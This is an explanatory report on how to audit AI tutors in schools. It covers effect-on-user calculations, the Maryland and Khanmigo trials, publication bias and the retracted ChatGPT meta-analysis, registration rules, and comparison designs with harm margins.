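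### From the effect of the offer to the effect on users

The safest estimate from a randomised trial is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tutor, whether or not students used it. It compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. It also suits a school's decision, because a school can offer a tutor but can't make every student use it well.

A parent whose child uses the tutor every day needs a different figure. The effect on users is the estimated effect on students who used the tutor because it was offered to them:

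effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the comparison group)

Suppose a school offers a tutor to 100 students, 60 use it, and the average for all 100 rises by three marks compared with a group that had no access. If the 40 who never used it gained nothing, the 60 users must have gained five marks on average, since 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects students only if they use the tutor. This assumption fails if a teacher given the tutor also sets more homework, or if users explain what they have learned to their friends. It also fails if auditors define "use" too strictly. If they count only students with at least ten sessions as users, the formula treats any effect on students with fewer sessions as an effect on users.

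At Carnegie Mellon, 59 of the 75 students offered the tutor had used it by the second midterm, and the estimated effect of the offer was a loss of 2.47 points. Dividing by 59/75 gives the estimated effect on the students who used it, a loss of about 3.1 points. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion, so this estimate is no more statistically significant than the original.

Auditors should explain exactly what they divided by, because results like Khanmigo's can be misread. The estimated effect of the offer in the second year was 0.084 SD. About 40% of the pupils' terms that year fell after they had left the remedial sessions, and dividing by the remaining 60% gives 0.14 SD for pupils who took part. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, calls this the more important number and describes it as the result when researchers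 "isolated only the students who stayed" in the sessions all year. But the 0.14 SD is the effect of the offer adjusted for pupils leaving, not a separate result for those who stayed.

Oreopoulos and Low kept every pupil in the analysis and scaled up the result, because isolating those pupils would have biased the comparison against Khan Academy. Pupils left the sessions when their scores rose enough. If the programme worked, the pupils it helped most were more likely to leave, so those who stayed were increasingly the ones it had helped least. Among pupils still in the sessions, those in the Khanmigo grades began each term about 0.09 SD behind the comparison pupils. Oreopoulos and Low warn that their scaled-up estimate of 0.14 SD is too high if pupils continue to benefit after leaving. The estimate is also for the whole programme, not for talking to Khanmigo alone.

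### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant and asked researchers there to test it before making it available to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of them to have the assistant on their course websites. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on readings, slides and other materials that the instructor selected.

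*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant when comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the 5% level. The abstract gives only the larger figure. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. When comparing sections of the same course, recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower with the assistant.

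Only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session, so these results are less alarming than they would be for a popular tutor. The assistant gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the term. Liu, Sweet and colleagues therefore say that their findings apply to the assistant as instructors set it up, not to guided AI tutoring in general.

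Students' requests fit this description. About 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or preparing for tests, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Most students had received no tutoring, so an auditor who knew only the product's name and the exam results could easily have reported, wrongly, that AI tutoring had failed.

#### Could so few users cause so large a loss?

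Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use of the assistant could not have caused the reported losses, because an offer that hardly anyone takes up should have an effect close to zero. He adds that most courses had essentially no use, and that most of the activity was in one or two science and technology courses around exam dates. If the losses are real, he says, the assistant must have affected students in some way other than through their use of it.

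The formula supports him. If the offer lowered grades by 0.29 SD only through the 15% who used the assistant, then

effect on users = −0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, in many cases after one conversation. If one session were too little to matter, only about 9% of students would count as users, and their loss would be over 3 SD. For participation in online activities, the same arithmetic gives about −6 SD per user, which is absurd. If users lost 0.20 SD, as in the better-designed American fraction experiment, the average across all students would fall by 0.03 SD.

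The researchers' own suggested explanation is that the assistant's presence made AI seem expected or permitted in a course, according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical commentary on the trial. The commentary also reports that grades were lower even among students who never opened the assistant. Students could have taken the official assistant as a sign that ChatGPT was acceptable too, and then used ChatGPT for their coursework. In that case, offering the assistant could have harmed many more than 15% of students, and dividing by 0.15 would be a mistake.

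This is possible, but the homework scores are evidence against it. Homework scores usually rise when students hand their homework to a chatbot, as they did in Strömberg and colleagues' data from China, but the estimated effects on homework scores in Maryland were zero or negative. If the explanation is right, students in courses with the assistant should also have used other chatbots more than students in the comparison courses did. A survey of both groups would test that.

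Instructors may also have changed how they taught. An instructor who expected the assistant to answer questions might have posted fewer discussion topics or quizzes, leaving students fewer activities to take part in. Some students who used the assistant said they asked their instructors fewer questions. But Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared them with non-users in the same courses, so the difference may only reflect which students chose to use it.

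The remaining possibility is chance. The trial had many students but only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they mark and how much they put online. Suppose the average grades that instructors give in the same course vary with an SD of 0.4, measured in units of the spread among students. With 15 instructors in each group, the standard error would be

0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15 SD

A gap of 0.29 SD or more would then appear about once in twenty trials even if the assistant did nothing. A few instructors with sparse course websites could have produced much of the fall in participation in the same way. Comparing the same instructors' grades and website activity from the previous autumn would help settle whether the assistant caused these gaps or they were already there.

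Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low use alone. Low use is a good reason to dismiss the claim that talking to the assistant lowered grades, but the findings still matter to the university's decision about whether to switch the assistant on, because offering it could lower grades by sending mixed signals about AI even if few students used it. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study". The university has delayed the wider release, which seems sensible because a delay does little harm when few students want the product.

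### The record an audit should keep

Auditors should start the record before students get the tutor and decide what counts as proper use before anyone sees the test results. For each class, the record should contain:

- The intended use in the vendor's own words, including how often, for what work and with what help from the teacher.
- Every tutor version and setting, with the dates of any change, because an average across two versions may describe neither of them.
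- Everyone offered the tutor, including students who never opened it or later left the class, because leaving may itself depend on the tutor's effect.
- Each student's weekly use, both in time and in work completed, and how often the student turned to the tutor after a mistake.
- A random sample of conversations each month, coded for whether the tutor gave answers away and whether students did any reasoning.
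- What comparison classes did instead, and how much students in both groups used other chatbots, according to an anonymous survey.
- The same teachers' results from at least one earlier year.

Most of this data already exists in the logs and school records. The survey is the main extra work, and the Maryland trial suggests it is worth doing, since students offered one chatbot can easily open another.

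When scores come in lower than expected, this record helps auditors to tell a harmful tutor from an unused one or a false alarm.

| Evidence | Harmful tutor | Unused tutor | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using it properly | Enough to account for the loss | Few | Any number |
| Effect of the offer | Loss | Close to zero | Apparent loss |
| Implied effect on users | Believable | Too uncertain to interpret | Often too large to believe |
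| Classes where hardly anyone used it | Little or no loss | No clear loss | Often a similar loss |
| Same teachers' earlier results | No gap | No gap | Sometimes a similar gap |
| Repeat in new classes | Loss returns | No clear loss while use stays low | Loss usually disappears |

For example, suppose 70% of students use a tutor regularly and offering it lowers scores on a delayed test by 0.14 SD. The implied loss among users is 0.20 SD, which is plausible given the trials of unrestricted chatbots. If the sampled conversations are full of complete solutions, and classes that ignored the tutor show no loss, the school should change the tutor's settings or withdraw it without waiting for a more conclusive study.

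The Maryland results look more like a false alarm, but the table can't rule out a real loss caused by how the university introduced the assistant. In that case, classes where no one used the assistant would also do worse, and the loss would appear again in a repeat study. The university would then need to give clearer rules about AI or change how instructors run their courses, since a better model wouldn't help.

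A harmful tutor can look safe when few students use it. If a tutor causes an average loss of 0.40 SD among its users but only 5% of students use it, the average loss across all students is 0.02 SD, which almost no audit would detect. The vendor might later redesign the tutor to start conversations automatically, and use might increase to 60%. If the new users were harmed as much as the old ones, the overall average loss would rise to 0.24 SD, although the model and its teaching instructions hadn't changed. Auditors who find very low use should therefore report that they don't yet know whether the tutor is safe, and test it again as soon as use rises.

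## How selective publication hides null and harmful results

A school that finds its AI tutor has lowered scores may switch the tutor off and tell nobody. This protects its own students, but other schools still hear only about the tutor's successes. Publication bias is the distortion caused when studies with favourable or significant findings are more likely to be published. It makes auditors' forecasts too optimistic, because auditors start from published studies, and it can also keep their own results from being published.

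### Where results disappear

Many studies never reach a journal. A doctoral student who finds no difference between two classes may see little point in writing up the result, and an editor may reject the paper as uninteresting. In *Estimating the Difference Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes*, Polanin, Tanner-Smith and Hennessy (2016) compared published with unpublished research across 81 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The published effects were 0.18 standard deviations larger on average, more than twice Khanmigo's estimated gain over a school year.

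Other results are left out of studies that do get published. *Outcome-Reporting Bias in Education Research* (Pigott, Valentine and colleagues, 2013) compared dissertations on educational programmes with their later published versions, and found that non-significant outcomes were 30% more likely than significant ones to be missing from the published version. If a tutor's evaluators measured homework, an end-of-unit test and a delayed test, but didn't report the delayed test, readers would lose the result most likely to reveal harm.

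Researchers can also choose subgroups after seeing the data. Suppose a tutor has no effect and its evaluators test ten classes separately. Each class has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A paper that reported only that class could describe its students and scores accurately and still mislead readers about the tutor.

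Vendors hold results that outsiders may not know exist. A company can compare two versions of a tutor on thousands of students within days. If it tests forty changes that make no difference, it can expect one statistically significant gain by chance, and it can advertise that one. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that big technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence because so much academic research on AI in education has been poor. Large, well-run company trials would be welcome only if the companies also published the disappointing results.

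### A useless tutor with an excellent record

Suppose 400 research teams test the same tutor, which has no effect at all. Each team has 64 students, 32 with the tutor and 32 without, so the standard error is

√(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25 SD

A significant gain must be at least 1.96 × 0.25, or 0.49 SD. By chance, about ten teams will find a gain that large, another ten will find a loss that large, and 380 will find nothing significant. If journals publish only the ten gains, the average published effect will be about 0.58 SD. (Values from a bell curve that land more than 1.96 standard errors above zero average 2.34 standard errors, and 2.34 × 0.25 ≈ 0.58.)

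Selective publication also exaggerates real effects when studies are small, but in this example there is no real effect. A reader would find ten independent trials that all agree, and every team that published may have worked honestly and carefully.

The published record would look almost the same if the tutor did harm. If it lowered scores by 0.20 SD, the statistically significant gains would still average about 0.57 SD. Significant gains would appear in about one trial in 350 instead of one in 40, but readers could notice this only if they knew how many trials had begun.

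Milder selection still creates a false benefit. If journals published all ten significant gains and a tenth of the other results, the 49 published studies would average 0.11 SD. If they published all 400 studies, the average would probably fall within 0.025 SD of zero, so these small trials could together give a very precise estimate.

### The ChatGPT meta-analysis that a journal retracted

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, students' perceptions of learning by 0.456, and higher-order thinking by 0.457. These effect sizes (g) include a small correction for sample size. They recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels. Williamson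 told 404 Media (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026) that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month.

In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that all three effects shrank greatly once they allowed for publication bias, and that the evidence for a benefit disappeared. The studies they reanalysed can't establish a benefit, though ChatGPT may still have one. They called for high-quality experiments registered in advance.

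Other critics found more basic problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reported many mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting. Two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan did not resolve these problems, so the critics urged the journal to consider retracting the paper.

Lawson and colleagues examined the 51 underlying studies for their own review and found that 31 had also been in the earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, so the two large positive results were far from independent. Of the other 20 articles, one duplicated another, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis.

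The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, after hundreds of other papers had cited the result. According to 404 Media, the journal cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions, and said Wang and Fan had not replied to correspondence about the retraction. The journal's note gave no further detail, and the passage 404 Media quoted did not mention publication bias. The retraction therefore fits the complaints about errors better than it confirms the reanalysis.

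*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Bartoš and colleagues, covers 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, including studies of AI from before ChatGPT. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.000 to 0.323, which means the true average has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical assumptions hold.

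The average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool. The preprint also gives a 95% prediction interval of −1.521 to 1.908 SD, the range in which the effect in a new study of this kind would probably fall. If effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that about 40% of them are negative. Much of the spread probably comes from different tests, different comparison groups and errors in the data, so this figure doesn't show that 40% of AI tutors do harm. Bartoš and colleagues looked for types of study with consistent benefits and found none. They also found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023.

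Published results vary so much that they are nearly useless for deciding how far to discount a new one. If the forecasting rule for the Sierra Leone trial used their average and spread (roughly 0.9 SD) as its prior, it would leave the measured gain of 0.258 SD almost unchanged. Auditors will get better forecasts from a smaller set of comparable trials whose funders published every result.

### How the corrections work

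A funnel plot shows each study's effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. If all the studies estimate about the same effect, the large ones cluster near it and the small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. When small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the wide end is empty.

Regression on the standard error puts a number on the imbalance. Suppose studies with standard errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 report average gains of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25 SD. These points lie on the line

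reported gain = 0.05 + 2 × standard error

Extending the line to a standard error of zero gives 0.05 SD, the expected gain in an extremely large study. But small programmes sometimes work better for real reasons, such as closer supervision, and then the regression removes part of a true benefit. The regression also can't be used on the 400 imaginary trials, because they all have the same standard error, so no line can be fitted.

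*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (2026) found a small average effect on learning, which stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when the researchers left out one study at a time. A regression test found no significant asymmetry in the funnel plot, and a second method estimated that no studies were missing. Both results are some evidence against publication bias, but such tests often miss it when there are few studies.

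Selection models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. They could detect the problem with the 400 imaginary trials. If the tutor raised scores by 0.58 SD, more than a third of trials with 64 students would fail to reach significance, so ten published trials that are all significant should look suspicious. These models do worse when results go unpublished for reasons unrelated to significance, or when researchers try several analyses until one is significant.

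Bartoš and colleagues average over many models because nobody knows exactly how results went missing. The models differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they assume publication bias, and those that predict the data better get more weight. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero twice, through its starting assumption about likely effect sizes and through the weight it gives to models with no effect. The interval probably begins at exactly 0.000 because of those no-effect models. The objection is a good reason not to treat an adjusted estimate near zero as proof that AI doesn't help students learn.

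The corrections can give widely different results for the same data. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) applied several of them to 291 estimates of students' learning loss during the pandemic, drawn from 42 studies.

| Method | Average effect on learning (SD) |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.140 |
| Regression on the squared standard error | −0.245 |
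| Selection model | −0.123 |
| Model averaging | −0.118 |
| Worst case, using only results that were not significant losses | +0.021 |

The regression made the estimated loss larger, although the studies most likely to be missing were those that found little or no loss. Luskova and colleagues distrust that figure because researchers use the same standard deviation to calculate an effect size and its standard error, which can make the two correlate even when no study is missing. They prefer an estimate of about −0.12 SD, which model averaging and another method designed for this problem both support. The last row is a stress test, not a serious estimate of the loss. These studies had a median of 50,000 students, and an auditor should be even more wary of a single corrected figure when it comes from dozens of small ChatGPT experiments.

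In *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (2024), model averaging reduced the median effect from 0.37 to 0.26 SD in psychology, from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. The drop to a third in research on AI and learning is severe, but economics had a similar one.

### Why a complete record can still be wrong

All these methods estimate what the average would be if every study had been published. If most of the studies compared ChatGPT with a weaker activity, such as writing essays without any feedback, even a perfect correction would not remove the advantage that comparison gave ChatGPT.

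Many of the studies that Wang and Fan pooled have this flaw. Lawson and colleagues could assess 46 comparisons from them, and in only three did both groups clearly have similar teaching methods, practice and study time. Assuming that every missing detail was satisfactory raises that number to 29. In 17 comparisons the teaching methods clearly differed, and in 16 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. In 14, the researchers described the comparison group's activity with little more than a label, such as "lecture method".

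In eight of the 46 comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. Only 28 measured learning directly and without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 18 of those 28, but only two of those 18 were clearly fair.

Reviewers should therefore judge whether the comparisons are fair before they correct for missing studies. If only two or three fair comparisons remain, no statistical method can replace new trials, and averaging all 46 would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

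### Do alarming findings now have an advantage?

A small study that finds AI makes students worse at thinking may now be easier to publish than one that finds nothing, because reports of such harm attract plenty of attention. Most worries about publication bias assume instead that journals and vendors prefer good news. The studies in Wang and Fan's review, which covers research up to early 2025, show no sign of a bias toward harmful results. Only one of the 28 comparisons that measured learning properly found that ChatGPT users did significantly worse.

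Recent press coverage of the Khanmigo trial adds to the concern. Pupils who used the program gained slightly more than those in the usual remedial lessons, but LA School Report said that learning gains were about the same as if students had not used it. EdWorkingPapers, which published the study, lists another article as reporting "no learning gains". Chalkbeat reported correctly that pupils using Khan Academy improved faster than the comparison group. Researchers can see which results get noticed when they choose which of their own to write up, although news coverage doesn't decide what journals accept.

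Research on pandemic learning loss offers a partial test, because the alarming result was also the expected one. When Luskova and colleagues corrected for publication bias, their preferred method reduced the estimated loss only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. But much of that research used large administrative records. A laboratory experiment with sixty students is far easier to abandon, so publication bias could be greater in research on harm from AI.

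Journals might also come to favour large effects in either direction. If they published the ten significant gains and the ten significant losses from the imaginary trials, the average effect would correctly be zero, but every published study would report a gain or loss of at least 0.49 SD. Readers would conclude that the tutor greatly helps some students and badly harms others, and researchers would spend years looking for the reason. A funnel plot would look balanced but be empty in the middle. Auditors should therefore publish null results as promptly as alarming ones.

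### Rules for audits

A registry is a public database in which researchers record, with a date, what they plan to measure before they know the answer. Registration can't make an audit well designed, but it lets outsiders see what is missing. Four rules would close most of the gaps through which results disappear:

- Register every audit before any outcome data arrive. The entry should name the tutor version, the students, the comparison, every outcome and test date, the main analysis and any subgroups. Earlier versions of the entry should stay public.
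- Publish every registered outcome by a fixed deadline, such as six months after the last test. This includes audits that stopped early. A plain table is enough if nobody wants to write a paper.
- Report how many audits of each tutor have begun, finished, stopped and missed their deadline. If a vendor advertises one of its own experiments, it should say how many similar ones it ran.
- Explain every departure from the plan and, where possible, give the result both with and without the change.

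Trials are registered at different stages. *AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), an entry for a trial of a mathematics tutor called NUMI, became public in August 2026, a year before the trial is due to start. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a British trial of Eedi that started in November 2025, but the first version of the entry is dated late July 2026. That trial runs until the end of 2027, so its main results may still have been far off when it was registered. Late registration doesn't prove that anyone changed a plan, but it means outsiders can't rule that out.

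Vendors that change their tutors often could file one standing plan with the same outcomes and analysis, then add a short entry for each new version. To protect vendors' product plans from competitors, a registry could keep technical details private until the deadline, as long as it made public that the audit exists and which outcomes it measures. Researchers should remain free to report harm they hadn't thought to look for, provided they label the finding as unplanned and test it again in a new audit.

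Publishing every result also lets researchers combine small audits. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) regularly update a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics. The first version pooled 15 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 SD. A similar meta-analysis of registered audits for each tutor would not depend on which results journal editors found interesting.

### Checking the Khanmigo trial against its registration

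The Khanmigo trial shows what an outsider can quickly learn from a registry. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), dates from April 2024, before the trial began. Its summary gives the number of schools as about 20, but other parts of the current entry give 22 and about 50. Oreopoulos and Low's detailed analysis plan, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (2026), gives 20, and their August 2026 report covers 18.

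The reasons the two schools are missing are documented. At one, a teacher who thought the platform was efficient added pupils to the grade using Khanmigo, which broke the random assignment. Oreopoulos and Low later reconstructed which pupils should have been in that grade, and including them did not materially change the main result. The other school had too few staff to run its remedial sessions. A third school left after the first year because it was closing, but it still counts among the 18.

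The one difference between the plan and the report is that the plan excluded the understaffed school only from the second year, whereas the report excludes it from both. Oreopoulos and Low disclose the change and explain that the staffing problems had existed throughout. Usage figures in the plan partly support this explanation. In the school's Khanmigo grade, an average of about 51 of 68 pupils were active in autumn 2024, but only 20 of 67 were that winter. An auditor should still ask for the first-year result with this school included.

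The outcomes also changed. In the AEA RCT Registry entry, the researchers listed English scores alongside mathematics as primary outcomes and said they hoped to survey pupils' attitudes to school. The plan names only mathematics outcomes, with the district's benchmark test and the state exam as joint main outcomes. English was probably dropped because the programme in the report covers only mathematics. The researchers gave the benchmark results in the August report and said the state exam results would follow, so readers should look for those before treating the trial as complete.

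The main weakness is that the registry received the plan on 14 May 2026, when Oreopoulos and Low already had scores from four of the five terms. They say they settled the exclusions before analysing outcomes, and nothing in their cautious report suggests that they chose an analysis to make Khanmigo look better. But outsiders have to take their word for it, which they wouldn't have to do if the same plan had been registered before the first test.

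## How to design continuous comparisons and alarm rules

A registered audit still needs a comparison group, and schools tend to lose theirs by giving everyone the tutor. Someone has to maintain a comparison deliberately, and five designs can do this while a tutor is in use.

| Design | What it estimates | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Effect of having the tutor, with all its updates, over months or years | Some students go without a tutor that may help them | Can't show which update caused a change |
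| Staggered introduction | Effect of getting the tutor earlier | Some schools wait | Ends when the last group gets the tutor |
| Random assignment of new versions | Difference between the new version and the old one | The vendor has to run both | Can't show whether either is better than no tutor |
| Random encouragement | Effect of urging students to use the tutor | A few messages | Usually changes use too little to reveal the tutor's own effect |
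| Scheduled weeks without AI, then an unaided test | What students can do alone at that point | A week of tutoring each term | Can't show the cause of a change without a comparison group |

### Holding the tutor back

A holdout group is the most direct way to measure whether students are better off with a tutor, and it can run for years. Online platforms have long used such groups because early results can mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of 15 platforms. In one example, Facebook removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

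Such reversals seem to be rare on platforms. In 200 Netflix experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months 95% of the time. But platforms usually measure the same behaviour both times, while tutor companies tend to measure practice early and schools need to know about unaided reasoning later. Strömberg and colleagues found that these two measures moved in opposite directions among the Chinese students they followed.

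*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts eventually end without anyone learning anything, so auditors should set the test dates at the start. They should also assign individual students or whole cohorts rather than grade levels. Oreopoulos and Low assigned grade levels in the Khanmigo trial, and because students moved up between the two years, a quarter of the second year's comparison students had already spent a year in the programme.

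Schools may accept a staggered introduction more readily, because everyone gets the tutor in the end. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) used this design with 55 classes in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They randomly chose which instructors would introduce their own AI teaching aids at once and which would wait a term. They compared each class with the same instructor's earlier terms, which removes lasting differences in how instructors mark. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD more with the AI aids (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

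That is encouraging, but the instructors built aids ranging from practice tutors to simulated business meetings, so the result doesn't measure the effect of any one tutor. All the instructors who had waited introduced their aids the next term, which ended the comparison before it could reveal slow effects. Li and colleagues also had to drop the exam results from ten class-terms because they couldn't be sure that students had taken the exams without AI. Auditors should arrange supervised exams before an audit begins.

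### Comparing versions and pausing AI

Vendors can assign new versions at random more easily than schools can withhold a tutor, since students may not notice which version they have. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months, each typically lasting a week or two. Most of them randomize conversations instead of students, so a student can get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. This is an efficient way to measure effects on the student's next answer, but it can't show how the versions differ in their effect on a test a month later, because both have taught the same student. An audit would have to keep each student in the same group across sessions, as was done in a live test in 13 high-school subjects (*Learning to Prompt*,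 2026).

Early results from a new version can also overstate the improvement. Udeshi and colleagues found that when they made Khanmigo better at withholding answers, pupils soon discovered new ways to coax the answers out of it, and some of the improvement disappeared. Comparing this month with last month would be even more misleading. Khanmigo's main measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because only the keener pupils are practising. Random assignment avoids this problem because both versions are used over the same holidays.

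Tests that compare each new version with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If five updates in a row each lower scores by 0.02 SD, probably none of the tests will detect a loss, yet students end up 0.10 SD worse off than with the original tutor. To measure the whole loss, auditors would need a holdout group that keeps the original version, which may be impossible if the company that supplies the model withdraws it.

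Scheduled weeks without AI are useful when a school can't set up a holdout group of students who don't use the tutor. Every class stops using the tutor for a week each term and then takes an unaided test. If scores fall from one year to the next, however, the cause could be the tutor, a new curriculum or a weaker year group. Randomly choosing which classes pause first would measure the effect of a week's break, not of a year's use. The results are most informative when a holdout group takes the same tests, but even then schools can't stop students from using ChatGPT at home.

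### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

Some universities can't withhold a tutor from any student. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, studied an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile that had its own version of ChatGPT, GPT-UAI, based on ten semesters of teaching materials. University rules required that every student have access to it, so Gallegos randomised encouragement instead. Before the midterm exam, 101 of the 303 students in the analysis received three messages recommending GPT-UAI.

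The encouragement messages raised the share of students who said they had used it by 11 percentage points, from 51%. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher in the encouraged group, with a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect of encouragement could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.17 SD to a gain of 0.28 SD.

The effect of GPT-UAI on students who used it because of the messages is far more uncertain. Dividing the messages' effect by the 11-point change in use gives a gain of about 0.5 SD, with a range from a loss of 1.6 SD to a gain of 2.5 SD. An encouragement trial that changes use this little needs about 80 times as many students as a trial in which everyone offered the tutor uses it and nobody else does. According to the trial's registry entry, *Teaching Econometrics with AI* (2025), Gallegos planned to detect an effect of about 0.3 SD, which is reasonable for testing a promising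 study aid but much too large for ruling out harm.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly divided the students again and emailed about half of them advice to ask GPT-UAI for step-by-step reasoning, request practice questions and check its answers. Final-exam grades were 0.22 SD higher in this group (standard error 0.10), and the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had open and multiple-choice parts, the gain came from the open questions. In the comparison group, 35% said they had also seen the advice, about half of them through classmates, so the effect of reading it was probably larger than 0.22 SD.

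The second experiment is fairly good evidence for giving students advice. It can't show that GPT-UAI itself helped, because both groups had it and the same advice would work with any chatbot. Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the two effects differ by only about 0.17 SD, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. The midterm result is too imprecise to show that encouragement alone does nothing.

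A similar trial at American University should measure use better because it was planned to track students' use of the tutor, whereas Gallegos had to rely on what students reported. In *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom*, Lau (2026) planned to send about 230 students one to four emails each. But because every student gets at least one email, use may differ even less between the groups than it did in Chile.

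### When the comparison group has ChatGPT

The comparison groups in the Chilean course and the Carnegie Mellon trial both had access to AI. In the Chilean course, 95% of the students who weren't sent the advice said they used ChatGPT or another general AI tool to study. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), which appears to be an earlier account of the Carnegie Mellon trial, says the course restricted outside resources only in exams.

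| What comparison students have | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| No AI at all, under supervision | Does using this tutor help or harm compared with using no AI? |
| Whatever chatbots they already use | Should the school add this tutor? |
| An older version of the tutor | Should the school accept the update? |
| The same tutor without encouragement or advice | Should the school promote it or teach students how to use it? |

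Researchers can answer the first question only for short periods. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes watched students in a computer lab, and almost nobody in the comparison group used AI. Rules without supervision are less effective. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of an experiment's comparison group secretly used AI. Fewer than half of them left direct evidence, such as pasted chatbot text, and the researchers inferred the rest from sudden jumps in answer length.

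The same paper calls its estimates conservative because this hidden use shrinks the apparent effect of AI. In an audit for harm, shrinking the effect is dangerous. Suppose a tutor and ordinary chatbots both lower scores by 0.20 SD. If 90% of the tutor group and 70% of the comparison group use one or the other, the measured loss is only 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.04 SD. The audit would show that the tutor is about as bad as what students were already doing, but a careless reader would conclude that it is safe.

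A harmful tutor can look helpful if students in the comparison group use other chatbots. Suppose those chatbots lower scores by 0.20 SD and 80% of the comparison group uses them, for an average loss of 0.16 SD. If everyone in the tutor group uses only the tutor, and it lowers scores by 0.05 SD, the audit will show a gain of 0.11 SD. The school should probably adopt the tutor, because its students would be better off than they are now. But it shouldn't tell parents that studying with the tutor is better than studying without AI.

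Auditors can't remove this problem from a year-long audit, so they should measure outside AI use in both groups as part of the fidelity record and say which question they have answered. Li and colleagues addressed it openly by requiring every instructor's design to go beyond what students already did with AI, so letting students use ChatGPT on their homework did not qualify.

### Setting a harm margin

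A small audit can nearly always report "no significant harm", because only a very large loss would be statistically significant. To call a tutor safe, auditors need evidence that any loss is smaller than the harm margin, which is the smallest loss the auditors would consider unacceptable. They need to set this margin in advance.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 SD. Auditors should compare it with the whole confidence interval for the tutor's effect.

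| 95% confidence interval (SD) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to +0.05 | Passes, because any loss is smaller than the margin |
| −0.04 to −0.01 | A real loss, but smaller than the margin |
| −0.12 to +0.04 | Inconclusive, although the loss is not significant |
| −0.14 to −0.02 | Alarm, because there is a real loss that may exceed the margin |

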